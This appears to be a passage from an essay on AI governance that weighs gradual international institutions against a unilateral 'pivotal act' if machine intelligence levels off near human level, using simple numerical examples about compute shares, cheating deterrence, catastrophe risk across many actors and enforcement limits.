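If machine intelligence levels off near the human level, a gradual process looks better than a pivotal act, partly because no actor is likely to have enough of an advantage to stop all the others alone. Cooperation can make up part of the shortfall. If five developers with equally good AI each own 18% of the world's computing power and a sixth owns the remaining 10%, none of the five is even twice as strong as the sixth. Together they can run nine times as many copies as the sixth, and their governments can add inspectors and control over chip supplies.

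The second is time. Bensinger fears delay because he expects the world to have only a few years after the first AGI, but a ceiling could give institutions much longer to negotiate and correct their mistakes. It would also make cheating less attractive, because arriving six months early would no longer bring permanent dominance if rivals soon caught up. If the prize for cheating fell from 100 to 10 while the penalty stayed at 25, inspectors would have to catch 29% of cheaters to deter cheating, down from 80%. Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties depends on an intelligence explosion, so it is much weaker if there is none.

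But a ceiling also lets many more actors reach the most dangerous level that AI can attain. Even AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous in large numbers, as Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes. Suppose each actor with such AIs has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The annual risk is then about 5% with five actors and 63% with 100. A pivotal process would have to cover all 100 for as long as their AIs were dangerous.

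Governments might also feel less urgency. Critch's plan relies on demonstrations that surprise influential people, and an AI that has stopped improving would surprise them less. Politicians could reasonably ask why they should restrict a useful technology whose worst recent incidents were minor. A sudden disaster might change their minds. Another commenter on Critch's earlier post observed that a shock like COVID-19 can change political actors' priorities, even though it doesn't make them smarter, so it helps to have plans and contacts ready before one happens. A draft treaty is useful preparation even if no government will sign it this year.

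Enforcement would face much the same obstacles as a pivotal act. Inspectors would still have to find small hidden projects, using AI no better than the AI helping to hide them. Sanctions might stop a company or a small state, but a nuclear-armed state could deter an attack on its data centres. Threats of sabotage, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would also depend on detection. A gradual process has better access than a lone attacker only where governments consent to inspections.

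A low ceiling is therefore a stronger reason to prefer institutions to a pivotal act than to expect institutions to succeed. Suppose a pivotal act has a 10% chance of working and an institutional process has a 20% chance. If a ceiling cuts the act's chance to 1% and leaves the process's chance unchanged, the process goes from twice as likely to work to 20 times as likely, but humanity's prospects are worse. They improve only if the extra time and the weaker temptation to cheat help the process more than the larger number of actors hurts it.

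The balance also depends on how long the ceiling lasts. If machine intelligence has reached a permanent limit, a treaty can start with loose inspections and improve over decades. If AI has stalled only because the next step costs too much, a cheaper method could restart the race within months, and the gain from cheating would rise sharply again. To prepare for that, states would need to agree to inspections strict enough for a fast race while progress was still slow and the danger seemed remote.
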